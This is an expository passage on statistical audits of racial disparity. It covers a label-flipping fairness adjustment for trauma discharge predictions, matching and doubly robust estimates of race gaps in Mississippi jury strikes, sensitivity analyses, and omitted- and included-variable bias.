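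A rough calculation suggests that the same effect could explain the whole rise in the trauma study. It assumes that the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who went to postacute care and one for those who went home, and that the curves are the same for both races. An AUC of 0.79 determines the distance between the curves. If the program flips the 1,181 worst-fitting outcomes in each group, the AUC of the same ranking rises to about 0.88.

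This calculation assumes that the researchers measured the 0.87 against adjusted outcomes, which is very likely. They describe the third tree as using adjusted data, and training on altered outcomes should not make a tree much better at predicting the original ones. Bandi and colleagues write that flipping improves accuracy only if the test data are less biased than the training data, and otherwise worsens it. The training and test parts of a single hospital record should be about equally biased. In Bandi and Bertsimas's tests on law students, criminal defendants and credit card users, flipping never changed the test AUC by more than about 0.01.

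A fair test would compare the model's advice with outcomes free of the suspected bias. *ABCFair* (2024) reports such a test on school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. Models that treated the groups more equally were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. An adjustment can therefore make a model more accurate even if it matches the original record less well.

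Few records contain a second, unbiased set of outcomes. For this reason, *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023), which tests ways of correcting labels on standard data sets, advises caution about its results. For trauma patients, independent doctors could read a sample of charts without knowing the patients' race and judge who needed postacute care. Researchers could then check whether the flipped outcomes matched those judgments more often than the original ones did.

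### Equal rates and equal need

The adjustment aims at demographic parity, meaning that a model gives the favourable prediction to the same share of each group. This is the right target for discharges if equal shares of Black and white patients need postacute care, but the group totals cannot show whether they do.

Bandi and Bertsimas recognise that a gap in bar examination results may come entirely from differences in merit, and that their measure of the gap "does not provide any evidence of bias". For patients, the equivalent of merit is medical need.

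Suppose doctors ignore race and send half of all severely injured patients and 5% of the others to postacute care. If 37% of white patients and 16% of Black patients have severe injuries, then 21.7% of white patients and 12.2% of Black patients will go to postacute care, almost the same rates as in the trauma record. The program would still make about 1,200 changes in each group, and each would replace a decision made without regard to race. If Black patients instead had the greater need, equal rates would leave too many of them without postacute care.

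Keeping the total fixed is a separate choice. For every Black patient the tool would newly recommend for postacute care, it would recommend sending home a white patient whose doctors had chosen postacute care. Raising the Black rate to the white rate instead would require about 2,950 more places and take none from white patients. If a barrier keeps Black patients out, as Gebran and colleagues suggest, this seems the more natural remedy, though it costs more.

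According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, clinical models more often aim for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in each group, which here would be the share of patients sent to postacute care whom the model correctly identifies. This standard allows the overall rates of predicted postacute care to differ between groups, but it assumes that the recorded discharge decisions were correct. If doctors wrongly sent many Black patients home, a model could reproduce the mistake and still meet the standard.

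This is the best argument for changing the outcomes. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly assumes that an unknown, unbiased outcome lies behind each recorded one. That is reasonable, but assuming that these unbiased outcomes occur at the same rate in both groups is a much stronger claim that needs medical evidence. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows mathematically that fairness constraints can undo errors caused by bias in the training data, depending on how the bias arose.

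### Insurance and injury severity

Thakur's poster lists the predictors as morbidities, "biostatistics" and injury severity. Insurance is not on that list, or among the features Gebran and colleagues report using for the adjustment. It is an obvious candidate to explain part of the gap, because a rehabilitation centre may refuse a patient who cannot pay.

Insurance differed by race during the study period. *Impact of Medicaid expansion on young adult firearm and motor vehicle crash* compares American states that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, with states that did not. Between 2011 and 2013, 50.8% of young Black firearm patients in the non-expansion states were uninsured, compared with 35.8% of young white patients. In the expansion states the shares were 42.1% and 36.4%, and they fell to about 11% and 10% after the expansion. Among people hurt in vehicle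 crashes, discharges to rehabilitation rose more for Black patients than for white patients after the expansion. The study found no significant racial difference of this kind among firearm patients, so the evidence that insurance explains the gap is weaker for the injuries that Gebran and colleagues studied.

*Factors Associated with Discharge to Skilled Nursing Facility Following Gunshot Wounds* (Eze, Leraas and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for insurance directly. It used 2019 records of 2,437 gunshot patients from the same national database, excluding those who died or had a routine discharge home. Black patients apparently made up 64.1% of those who went home with nursing visits or similar help, but only 44.6% of those who went to a nursing facility. (The abstract presents these figures as shares of all Black patients, which cannot be right because they add up to more than 100%.) The researchers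 then adjusted for age, race, insurance, length of stay and severity. They list age, Medicaid, Medicare (the public insurance mainly for older people) and length of stay, but not race, as independently associated with going to a nursing facility.

This suggests that insurance and age may account for much of the gap, but it doesn't establish that they do so in the earlier study. Eze and colleagues compared two kinds of further care, whereas Gebran and colleagues compared further care with going home. A feature that isn't statistically significant in a sample of this size may still have an effect. Adjusting for length of stay is also questionable, because patients may stay longer while they wait for a place.

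Insurance does not explain every gap of this kind. *Short-Term Outcomes of Ethnic and Racial Minority Pediatric Patients* found that children from minority groups in Texas were less likely than white children to go to inpatient rehabilitation after a brain injury, even after adjustment for severity and insurance. Insurance may itself be a consequence of racial inequality, so whether an audit should adjust for it depends on what the audit is meant to show.

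The hospital is another possible confounder. If Black patients more often go to hospitals that send few people of any race to postacute care, pooling the hospitals will create a racial gap, as pooling trials can in the jury record. The features on the poster do not include the hospital or the state.

Location did matter in *Using machine learning to advance disparities research*, a study of waiting times for opioid treatment. Its tree predicted the estimated racial gap in waiting instead of the wait itself. The tree split first on state, and the largest increase in Black patients' probability of waiting at least a day was 3.4%, among people in one group of states who were not homeless. A similar tree could show where the discharge gap is concentrated.

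### The case for using the tool

A model trained on past discharges will repeat their racial gap in its recommendations, and hospitals that follow those recommendations will produce more records with the same gap. Leaving out race does not reliably prevent this, as Bandi and colleagues note, because proxies for race remain in the data. Gebran and colleagues, who wanted to prevent this further harm, argue that a readable tree lets people see such a pattern and correct it before the model makes recommendations.

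This is a good reason not to use an unadjusted model to recommend discharges, but it doesn't establish that the adjusted recommendations are better for patients. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review of the wider field, stresses that the right correction depends on what produced the disparity. If doctors underestimate the needs of Black patients, a tool that prompts them to reconsider might help. If the patients lack insurance, they will still need a way to pay for the rehabilitation centre, even if the recommendation changes.

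Trials in hospitals could show whether such tools help, but they are rare. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, before the trauma study. Most reported reducing bias, as measured by comparisons between groups, but none had tested its method in a real clinical setting. A useful trial of a tool designed to equalise rates would have to measure how well patients recover, including the white patients the tool would send home.

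## Matching and doubly robust estimates from the same jury records

Two other teams estimated an average difference between Black and white jurors in the Mississippi record, adjusting for dozens of features at once instead of first reducing them to a short list. DeCamp and DeCamp paired jurors of different races whose recorded features were similar. Guo and colleagues combined a model of strikes with a model of race.

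### Propensity score matching

Because hardly any two jurors match on every recorded feature, propensity score matching compares them on a single number, the estimated probability that a juror with those features is Black. DeCamp and DeCamp used it as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts a juror's race from 42 other features, and save each juror's predicted probability.
2. Put the jurors in random order and pair each Black juror with the white juror whose probability is closest, allowing a difference of at most 0.01.
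3. Drop everyone without a partner.
4. Compare the strike rates of the Black and white jurors who remain.

This works because, if the model of race is right, jurors with the same score are equally likely to be Black whatever their other features. Among jurors with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% of those who know the defendant are Black, and so are 60% of those who do not. Knowing the defendant is therefore equally common among the Black and white jurors in this group, and the same holds for every other feature in the model.

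In DeCamp and DeCamp's prosecution sample, all 42 features met even the strictest of the usual standards for balance across pairs, but the two jurors in a pair can still be quite different. In their model, hesitation about the death penalty multiplies the odds of being Black by 3.98 and past jury service multiplies them by 0.37, for a combined factor of 1.47. Being a woman also multiplies the odds by 1.47. A man who hesitates about the death penalty and has served on a jury therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical woman to whom neither applies, although prosecutors would see the two very differently. So a matched pair cannot replace the side-by-side comparison of two jurors that a court makes under *Batson*.

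According to the abstract of their study, the prosecution was 4.51 times as likely to strike a Black juror as a white juror, and the defence was 4.21 times as likely to strike a white juror as a Black juror. The strike rates show that both figures are rate ratios. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from the same rates.

| | White jurors struck | Black jurors struck | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
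|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, all eligible jurors | 10.6% | 51.5% | 4.86 | 9.0 |
| Prosecution, 618 matched pairs | 10.2% | 46.0% | 4.51 | 7.5 |
| Defence, all eligible jurors | 46.8% | 10.2% | 4.59 | 7.7 |
| Defence, 340 matched pairs | 42.1% | 10.0% | 4.21 | 6.5 |

Matching narrowed the prosecution's gap from 41 to 36 percentage points, almost entirely by lowering the Black strike rate. That rate fell because 151 of the 769 eligible Black jurors had no close white counterpart and dropped out, and prosecutors had struck most of them. From the rates in the table, prosecutors struck about 396 Black jurors in all and 284 of those in matched pairs, which leaves about 112 of the 151 unmatched jurors, or 74%. These jurors clearly differed from the rest, although DeCamp and DeCamp write that the random order prevents any bias in who is lost. The unmatched jurors probably had several of the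 features that were much more common among Black jurors, such as knowing the defendant. We can't tell from the record how prosecutors would have treated white jurors with the same answers, because there were hardly any. The estimate of 4.51 therefore applies only to the four-fifths of Black jurors who were matched.

Matching has two advantages over regression: it needs no assumption about how the features combine to produce a strike, and it shows which jurors have no counterpart. DeCamp and DeCamp prefer matching for a different reason. They argue that regression splits the overlapping effects of correlated features between those features. This is not quite right, because a regression coefficient for race already relies on the part of race that the other features do not predict.

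The model can be criticised for leaving out the offence, although it includes the county, the judge, the prosecutors and the defendant's race. A juror in a drug case may therefore be matched with one in a capital case, where the prosecution had twice as many strikes. DeCamp and DeCamp argue that such mismatches average out over hundreds of pairs. They also left out any feature on which fewer than ten jurors differed from the rest, which is probably why refusal to impose the death penalty is missing. That omission hardly matters, since nine jurors could change the strike rate of 769 people by little more than one percentage point.

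Before matching, the ratio of strike rates was higher in trials of Black defendants (5.82) than in all trials (4.86). After matching, it was about the same (4.42 and 4.51). This conflicts with Dunn and Zhuo's regression model, in which the racial gap is wider when the defendant is Black. But the matched comparison is a weak test, because trials of Black defendants supply 78% of the eligible Black jurors in the full sample, so the two groups being compared mostly overlap.

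The defence's strikes fell mainly on white jurors, so they may have offset the prosecution's. In a separate study of 208 Mississippi trials, DeCamp and DeCamp found that peremptory strikes did not significantly change the average share of Black jurors but made that share vary more from jury to jury.

### The doubly robust estimate

Guo and colleagues estimated the average conditional disparity for 2,282 strike-eligible jurors, 741 of them Black and 1,541 white. They used 120 features, including education, marital status, religion, type of crime, jurors' answers, judge, county and prosecutor.

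The method requires three predictions for each juror. Let m₁(x) be the predicted chance of a strike for a Black juror with features x, m₀(x) the same for a white juror, and e(x) the predicted chance that a juror with those features is Black. Let a be 1 if the juror is Black and 0 if white, and let y be 1 if the prosecution struck the juror and 0 if not. The estimated gap is the average over all jurors of

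[ m₁(x) + a(y − m₁(x)) / e(x) ] − [ m₀(x) + (1 − a)(y − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x)) ]

Without the fractions, the estimate would be the average difference between two predictions, and any error in the model of strikes would carry over into it. The fractions correct the predictions using the model's errors on real jurors. A Black juror with features that are rare among Black jurors gets a large weight, because that juror represents many white jurors with the same features.

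An invented record of 400 jurors shows how the correction works.

| Knows the defendant | Black jurors (struck) | White jurors (struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 (56) | 20 (8) |
| No | 60 (24) | 240 (24) |

The gap is 30 points in each row (70% against 40%, and 40% against 10%), but the raw gap is 45 points because a larger share of Black jurors than white jurors know the defendant. Suppose the model of strikes ignores this feature and predicts 57.1% for every Black juror and 12.3% for every white juror. If the model of race is right, e(x) is 0.8 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. The correction then lowers the average for Black jurors from 57.1% to 47.5% and raises the average for white jurors from 12.3% to 17.5%, giving the correct gap of 30 points. If the model of strikes is right and the model of race is wrong, the errors in each row cancel, so the correction is zero and the gap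 is again 30 points. If both models ignore the feature, the estimate is the raw gap of 45 points.

This is why statisticians call the estimate doubly robust. *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) describes the property as consistency when either model is correctly specified. In practice both models are usually a little wrong, and the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two moderate errors cause less bias than one would in a plain regression. Researchers can therefore use flexible machine-learning models, which need more data to become accurate, and still calculate a valid confidence interval. The guarantee does not cover bias from features missing from the records.

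Guo and colleagues estimate that the strike rate is 37 percentage points higher for Black jurors than for white jurors (95% interval 31 to 42), with an odds ratio of 6.91. If the odds ratio comes from the adjusted average rates, those rates must be about 12% for white jurors and 49% for Black jurors, which makes Black jurors about 4 times as likely to be struck. Guo correctly writes of nearly seven times the odds, but their presentation describes Black jurors as "nearly 7× more likely to be struck".

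The presentation does not report which learning algorithms produced the predictions or how large the weights became. Guo wrote in March 2026 that the full paper would soon be public, and Guo's project page, *Industry Experience*, lists it as "Submission in progress". Outsiders cannot check these details until the paper appears.

### How the gap varies between jurors

The same calculation can show for which kinds of juror the gap is wide. Each juror contributes one score to the average above. A single score means little, because dividing by a small probability can push it far beyond 100 points, but averages of many scores are informative. Regressing the scores on the features estimates the gap for each kind of juror. *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) analyses this method, the DR-Learner.

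Guo and colleagues report two very different figures for the spread. The gaps fitted by the DR-Learner have a standard deviation of 7 points, while a formula that corrects for errors in those gaps gives 22 points, with an interval from 19 to 24. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of jurors would have a gap between 30 and 44 points by the first figure, and between 15 and 59 by the second.

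Some difference is expected, since a regression on noisy scores smooths out real variation. But the variances are 0.005 and 0.05, so if both calculations use the same fitted gaps, nine-tenths of the larger one comes from the correction. That is a reason to treat the 22-point estimate as less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Both figures measure only the variation that recorded features can account for, as *Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning* (2023) explains for the effects of programmes.

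The researchers then measured how much variance each feature explains on its own and how much explained variance is lost when that feature is left out.

| Feature | Share lost without it | Share on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Family or friend accused of a crime | 22% | 13% |
| Knows the defendant | 7% | 8% |

When the researchers left out one feature at a time, having family or friends in law enforcement ranked second, with a share of 8.5%. These shares do not show the direction of a difference, but Guo reports a larger gap for jurors who know the defendant or whose family or friends have been accused.

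Dunn and Zhuo's tree also had significant gaps in the leaves for these two features. The widest gap they reported, 65 points, was among jurors who knew the defendant, but having an accused relative or friend accounts for more of the variance. Both results can be right because a feature's share of the variance depends on how common it is as well as how much it changes the gap. If a fraction q of jurors have a yes-or-no feature, the variance it accounts for on its own is q(1 − q)d², where d is the difference in the gap between jurors with and without it. If, for example, a quarter of jurors have an accused relative or friend and 8% know the defendant, shares of 13% and 8% would correspond to differences of about 19 and 23 points, so the rarer feature would have the larger effect.

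Guo interprets the pattern as a sign that prosecutors are more likely to act on a race-neutral reason when the juror is Black. Part of the pattern could also come from measuring the gap in percentage points. With a constant odds ratio of seven, the gap is 30 points where prosecutors strike 8% of white jurors and 44 points where they strike 20%. But the gap can't exceed about 45 points at that odds ratio, so the 65-point gap among jurors who knew the defendant is better evidence for Guo's interpretation than a moderately wider gap would be.

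### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates from this record range from 3.5 to 6.9 as ratios and from 37 to 65 in percentage points. The table compares them, and its last column converts each result into an odds ratio where the study gives rates.

| Source and method | Jurors | Reported estimate | Scale | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft, no adjustment | Eligible jurors in 225 trials | 4.4 | Ratio of rates | 7.9 |
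| Craft, stepwise logistic regression | Eligible jurors in 89 trials | 6.67 (also given as 6½) | Odds ratio | 6.67 |
| DeCamp and DeCamp, no adjustment | 2,420 | 4.86 | Ratio of rates | 9.0 |
| DeCamp and DeCamp, matching | 1,236 (618 pairs) | 4.51 | Ratio of rates | 7.5 |
| DeCamp and DeCamp, matching, defence strikes | 680 (340 pairs) | 4.21 (white to Black) | Ratio of rates | 6.5 |
| Dunn and Zhuo, sparse logistic regression | About 1,700 | 3.5 | Odds ratio from a penalised model | 2.6 (white defendant) or 4.8 (Black defendant) |
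| Dunn and Zhuo, tree, jurors who know the defendant | Not reported | 85% against 20% | Strike rates | 23 |
| Guo and colleagues, doubly robust | 2,282 | 37 points | Difference in rates | 6.9 |

The most misleading difference between the estimates comes from their scales. DeCamp and DeCamp's 4.51 looks much smaller than the reporters' 6.67, but converted to an odds ratio it is 7.5. The disparity is 36 percentage points with matching and 37 with the doubly robust method.

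The methods also average over different groups of jurors. Matching covers the Black jurors who had a white counterpart, and those counterparts. The doubly robust estimate covers all 2,282 jurors, two-thirds of them white, so it depends on predicting how prosecutors would have treated Black jurors who gave answers typical of white jurors, and vice versa. The leaf covers only one small group. Dunn and Zhuo's coefficient is smaller at least partly because their software shrinks coefficients towards zero.

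Even without shrinkage, an odds ratio from a regression can differ from one calculated from average rates. Suppose half of all jurors of each race have a feature that prosecutors dislike. Prosecutors strike 50% of the white jurors who have it and 5% of those who do not, and being Black multiplies the odds by ten in both groups. They then strike 91% and 34% of the Black jurors. The average rates are 63% for Black jurors and 27.5% for white jurors, which gives an odds ratio of 4.4 rather than ten. The feature is equally common in both races, so it isn't a confounder. The gap arises because odds ratios do not average the way differences in rates do, so the last column of the table is only a rough comparison.

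Allowing for these differences, the studies of prosecution strikes agree fairly well, and the racial gap remains when the method changes. But the studies all rely on the same journalists' coding, so a feature missing from it could affect every estimate.

### How much an unrecorded feature would have to explain

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong unrecorded confounders would have to be to overturn a result. DeCamp and DeCamp used a method by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. In a perfectly matched pair, each juror is equally likely to be the Black one. An unrecorded feature could make these chances unequal, and a number called gamma (Γ) limits how unequal they can be. If Γ is 4, one juror's odds of being Black can be up to four times the other's, or a chance of up to 80% instead of 50%. The method then uses the worst case for how closely the unrecorded feature predicts strikes.

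The prosecution result stays statistically significant until Γ reaches 4.109, and the defence result until 1.766. DeCamp and DeCamp take the first figure to mean an unrecorded feature that would more than quadruple the odds of striking Black jurors. But Bonvini and Kennedy (2019) explain in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding* that Γ limits the link between the unrecorded feature and the treatment, here race, and often leaves the feature's link with the outcome, here being struck, unrestricted.

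In DeCamp and DeCamp's own model of race, knowing the defendant and having a past accusation are both linked to race more strongly than this. However, these features are uncommon, and an unrecorded feature would have to distort most pairs and almost determine the strikes.

Mitra and Roy's calculation for North Carolina gives a more intuitive threshold. If the ratio of rates is R, an unrecorded feature must have an association of at least R + √(R(R − 1)) with both race and strikes to explain the whole result. For R = 4.51 this is 8.5, compared with 2.9 in North Carolina. A single trait is unlikely to be that strongly associated with both, though several together might be.

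#### The 44% figure

Guo and colleagues used Bonvini and Kennedy's method, which varies the share of jurors with unrecorded confounders instead of the confounders' strength. The method assumes that the recorded features are enough for a fair comparison for some jurors but may be badly misleading for the others. For the second group, it assumes the worst case, in which prosecutors would have struck every Black juror if that juror had been white, and would have accepted every white juror if that juror had been Black.

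If jurors were alike apart from race, with strike rates of 49% for Black jurors and 12% for others, and about a third were Black, the worst case would replace an affected juror's gap of 37 points with one of about −25. The average gap would then reach zero when 60% of jurors were affected. Real jurors differ, and the method assumes that the affected jurors are those whose worst cases would reduce the average gap most, which lowers the threshold. Guo and colleagues find that 44.4% of the sample would have to be affected before the data were compatible with no gap (95% interval 41.1% to 47.7%).

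This result assumes that, among jurors of the same race with the same recorded features, prosecutors struck affected and unaffected jurors at the same rate. The assumption fails in the case that critics of these studies have in mind, where a prosecutor strikes jurors who seem hostile and nobody recorded the hostility. In that case, the jurors whose manner mattered are the ones the prosecutor struck.

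As a rough calculation, suppose about 310 of the 741 Black jurors had an unrecorded trait that always led to a strike, and no white juror had it. Prosecutors would then have struck only about 12% of the remaining Black jurors, the same as the white rate. The trait would explain the entire gap although only 14% of the sample had it. It is hard to believe that two-fifths of Black jurors and no white jurors had such a trait, but the example shows that the threshold could be below 44%. Bonvini and Kennedy note that the bounds can only widen without the assumption, so the true threshold is 44% or lower.

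The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the gap. Bonvini and Kennedy applied their method to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. Thirty-day survival was 3.7 percentage points lower with the catheter, and the threshold under the same assumption was 4.0% of patients. The gap in jury strikes is ten times as large, and its threshold is roughly ten times as high. A high threshold doesn't mean that a study adjusted well. Bonvini and Kennedy warn that a study that adjusts for no confounders may look more robust than a careful one because its estimate is further from zero.

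### What flexible methods gain and lose

The doubly robust method avoids several weaknesses of the simpler models. It does not drop a confounder just for being a weak predictor of strikes, and it does not assume that race has the same odds ratio for everyone. It also estimates the average gap directly, with an interval. A sparse regression gives a coefficient instead, and a tree gives gaps for groups that the software chose for predicting strikes.

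The drawback of the doubly robust estimate is that nobody can read the models behind it. A judge can follow the four questions in Dunn and Zhuo's decision tree and recount the jurors in a leaf by hand. To check the 37-point estimate, an expert would need the data, the code and the fitted models, and would still have no short explanation of why a particular juror had a high predicted chance of being struck. Matching is in between. Its final comparison is only two percentages, but the pairs depend on a regression with 42 features.

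An auditor can recover some of the readability by using the flexible models only for the adjustment. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) describes how researchers can regress the doubly robust scores on a chosen set of features, which may be much smaller than the set used for adjustment. For the jury record, the result could be a table that a court could read as easily as the leaves of a tree. It would have four rows, one for each combination of knowing the defendant and having an accused relative. Each row would give the racial gap after adjustment for all 120 features, with an interval.

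## When a disparity counts as an effect of race

After adjusting for 120 features, Guo still reports a 37-point gap between the strike rates of Black and white jurors. An auditor who calls this gap an effect of race is claiming that prosecutors would have struck fewer of the same Black jurors if those jurors had been white. No record contains that comparison, because each juror has one race and faces the decision once. Whether the adjusted gap can stand in for it depends on which features the auditor holds fixed, how people came to be in the record, and what changing a person's race would mean.

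### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express such claims with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from different versions of the same event. Let Yᵢ(b) be 1 if the prosecution would strike juror i when it perceives the juror as Black, and 0 if it would not. Let Yᵢ(w) be the same for a juror it perceives as white. The effect of race on this juror is Yᵢ(b) − Yᵢ(w), which is 1 if the prosecution would strike the juror only as a Black person. The auditor can observe just one of the two values, so the realistic goal is an average:

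E[ Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1 ]

M = 1 means the person reached the decision stage, which for jurors means being strike-eligible. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* uses this quantity for prosecutors' charging decisions, where M = 1 means the police arrested the person. The quantity corresponds closely to what American lawyers call disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their race. *Batson* forbids this in jury selection.

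The auditor can calculate the average from a decision record if two conditions hold. One is ignorability: among people who reached the decision and share the same recorded features, perceived race must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. Black and white jurors with the same answers would then have fared alike, on average, if the prosecution had perceived them all as the same race. The other condition is overlap, which means that every combination of features occurs among both Black and white people. The average effect then equals

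Σₓ (decision rate for Black people with features x − decision rate for white people with features x) × (share of all people with features x)

This is the conditional disparity, averaged over everyone in the record. Regression, matching and the doubly robust method approximate this average in different ways, over all or part of the record. An auditor can check overlap by counting people, but can't confirm ignorability from the record, because it depends on facts that may not be recorded.

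### An omitted feature

Suppose an auditor has a table of 400 arrests, half of them of Black suspects. Prosecutors charged 80 people in each group, so the table shows no disparity in charging. But the prosecutors also read witness statements, which the table leaves out. Only those statements and race affect their decisions.

| Witness statement | Black suspects (charged) | White suspects (charged) |
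|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 (35, or 70%) | 100 (60, or 60%) |
| No | 150 (45, or 30%) | 100 (20, or 20%) |
| Total | 200 (80, or 40%) | 200 (80, or 40%) |

Within each row, Black suspects are 10 points more likely to face charges, and this is the effect of race. A witness statement raises the chance of a charge by 40 points for either group, but only 25% of the Black suspects' cases have one, compared with 50% of the white suspects' cases. In percentage points, the gap that the auditor observes is

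effect of race + (effect of a statement × difference in how common statements are) = 10 + 40 × (0.25 − 0.50) = 0

The difference between this result and the true effect is omitted-variable bias. If the two shares were the other way round, the same formula would give a gap of 20 points, double the true effect. The bias disappears only if prosecutors ignore the missing feature or if it is equally common in both groups. A larger record wouldn't reduce it, and neither would a better way of choosing features, since no software can choose a column that isn't there. (The sensitivity analyses of the jury data estimate how strong such a missing feature would have to be.)

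### Features that exist because of race

Adjusting for a feature can remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure if race affected the feature or whether anyone recorded it. Recording and adjusting for as many features as possible is therefore not always a safe precaution.

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court counted the questions the State asked potential jurors at Curtis Flowers's sixth trial. The State asked 145 questions of the five Black jurors it struck, an average of 29 each, and 12 of the 11 white jurors who served, about one each. (Guo attributes these averages to "the Flowers trials", but they come from the sixth trial alone.) The State asked Dianne Copper, a Black woman, 18 follow-up questions about her relationships with Flowers's family and with witnesses, but asked Pamela Chesteen, a white woman who knew several members of the family, no individual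 questions about them. When Tashia Cunningham, who is Black, testified that she worked with Flowers's sister but not closely, the State called a witness to contradict her.

The Court explained that a prosecutor can distort the record by questioning Black jurors until a usable reason for a strike emerges, while avoiding learning anything similar about white jurors. The Court added that unequal questioning may have ordinary reasons and doesn't violate *Batson* by itself.

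Suppose an audit covers 100 Black and 100 white jurors, and 40% of each group have a relative who has been accused of a crime. Before asking any questions, a prosecutor decides to strike 50 of the Black jurors and 10 of the white jurors, and the difference is due only to race. He then questions these 60 people closely to find reasons for striking them. The record therefore shows an accused relative for 20 Black jurors and four white jurors, and "no" for everyone else.

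| Accused relative on record | Black jurors (struck) | White jurors (struck) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 (20) | 4 (4) | 0 points |
| No | 80 (30) | 96 (6) | 31 points |

The raw gap of 40 points is entirely an effect of race. Adjusting for whether a juror has an accused relative reduces it to 27.5 points, because the gap is zero for the 24 jurors in the first row. The adjustment removes almost a third of a real effect, even though accused relatives played no part in the decision. Having an accused relative would also look like an excellent reason for a strike, since the prosecutor struck every juror who had one.

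It is unclear how much this affects the Mississippi record. At Flowers's sixth trial, the lawyers questioned the jurors as a group first, then followed up with individuals. Broad questions to the whole group, such as whether anyone has ever faced an accusation, give white jurors the same chance to answer as Black jurors. White jurors may not have had the same chance to give details that come out only in follow-up questions. An auditor with transcripts could count the questions each juror received and compare the counts by race. Guo points out that the Washington and California rules on strikes already direct judges to consider whether a lawyer questioned the struck jurors more, or differently.

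Whether an auditor should adjust for a juror's answers depends largely on when the auditor imagines the juror's race changing. If it changes just before the strike, the answers are already fixed and belong in the adjustment. If it changes before the questioning, the answers are partly consequences of race. In charging decisions, a police officer writes the report and a prosecutor reads it, so *A Causal Framework* can treat the report as fixed before the prosecutor learns the suspect's race. In jury selection, the same prosecutor sees the jurors, questions them and decides whom to strike. The paper concedes that discrimination in the later steps is hard to isolate when one person makes all the decisions.

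### Included-variable bias and risk-adjusted regression

Adjustment can also hide a disparity when nobody has manipulated the record. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a company that promoted only employees with a high-school diploma. The diploma had little to do with doing the job well, and Black employees were much less likely to have one. The U.S. Supreme Court held the rule unlawful whatever the company's motive. Discrimination through an unjustified rule that falls more heavily on one group is called disparate impact.

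*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company where 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma, and experience is distributed equally in both groups. The company never promotes anyone without a diploma, and it promotes employees with one at rates that rise steadily with experience, from 0% to 100%. It therefore promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees. Among people with equal experience, the average gap is still 20 points, but among people with equal experience and the same education, it is zero.

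The zero correctly shows that the company ignored race once it knew about the diploma. But as a measure of the rule's impact, it has included-variable bias, because adjusting for the diploma treats it as a legitimate reason. Lawyers and economists often adjust for every recorded feature, in what they call a kitchen-sink regression, and so accept all of them as legitimate.

Leaving out the bad features is seldom as easy as in *Griggs*, since most features carry at least a little relevant information. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose to let each feature count only as far as it predicts what the decision is supposed to achieve. They call the method risk-adjusted regression and demonstrate it on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have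 stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the legitimate aim is to find weapons. The method has three steps:

1. Among people whom officers frisked, model the chance of finding a weapon from all recorded features, including race.
2. Use this model to estimate the risk μ for everyone whom officers stopped, and fit a logistic regression of frisks on race and risk alone: log odds of a frisk = θ(race) + g(μ), where g is a flexible curve.
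3. Check how the result would change if officers had acted on signs of risk that nobody recorded.

| Adjustment | Odds ratio, Black to white | Odds ratio, Hispanic to white |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All recorded features | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The risk-adjusted gap is wider than the raw one because, among the people officers stopped, white people were more likely to carry a weapon (2.7%) than Black (1.5%) or Hispanic people (1.7%). The kitchen-sink estimate is small partly because it adjusts for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which hardly predicted weapons. The disparities remained even when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded sign that tripled the odds of both being frisked and having a weapon.

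These odds ratios don't show that officers considered race. In artificial data built so that race played no part in the decision to frisk, Jung and colleagues found true risk-adjusted odds ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, while the kitchen-sink regression correctly found almost no direct use of race. The two regressions are suited to different legal questions. But a kitchen-sink regression can also miss intent. In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) argue that researchers adjust for too much even when they study disparate treatment, because a decision-maker can discriminate through a neutral-looking feature. For example, lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, and a regression that adjusted for neighbourhood would not have detected the discrimination.

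Risk-adjusted regression doesn't transfer well to jury strikes. Nobody observes how a struck juror would have voted, so there is no outcome from which to estimate risk. The method is also objectionable in principle because its first step may use race to predict the outcome. If Black jurors were less likely to convict, the method would count some of the extra strikes against them as justified, even though *Batson* forbids prosecutors to reason this way.

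### Which features an audit may allow for

Health researchers have a more general way to handle the choice. In *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to declare which features are "allowable", meaning that differences in them are a fair reason for a difference in outcomes. In their example, a racial gap in uncontrolled high blood pressure, age and sex are allowable, so the analyst compares patients of the same age and sex. Neighbourhood disadvantage helps to predict blood pressure, but it is not allowable, so it is not part of the definition of the gap.

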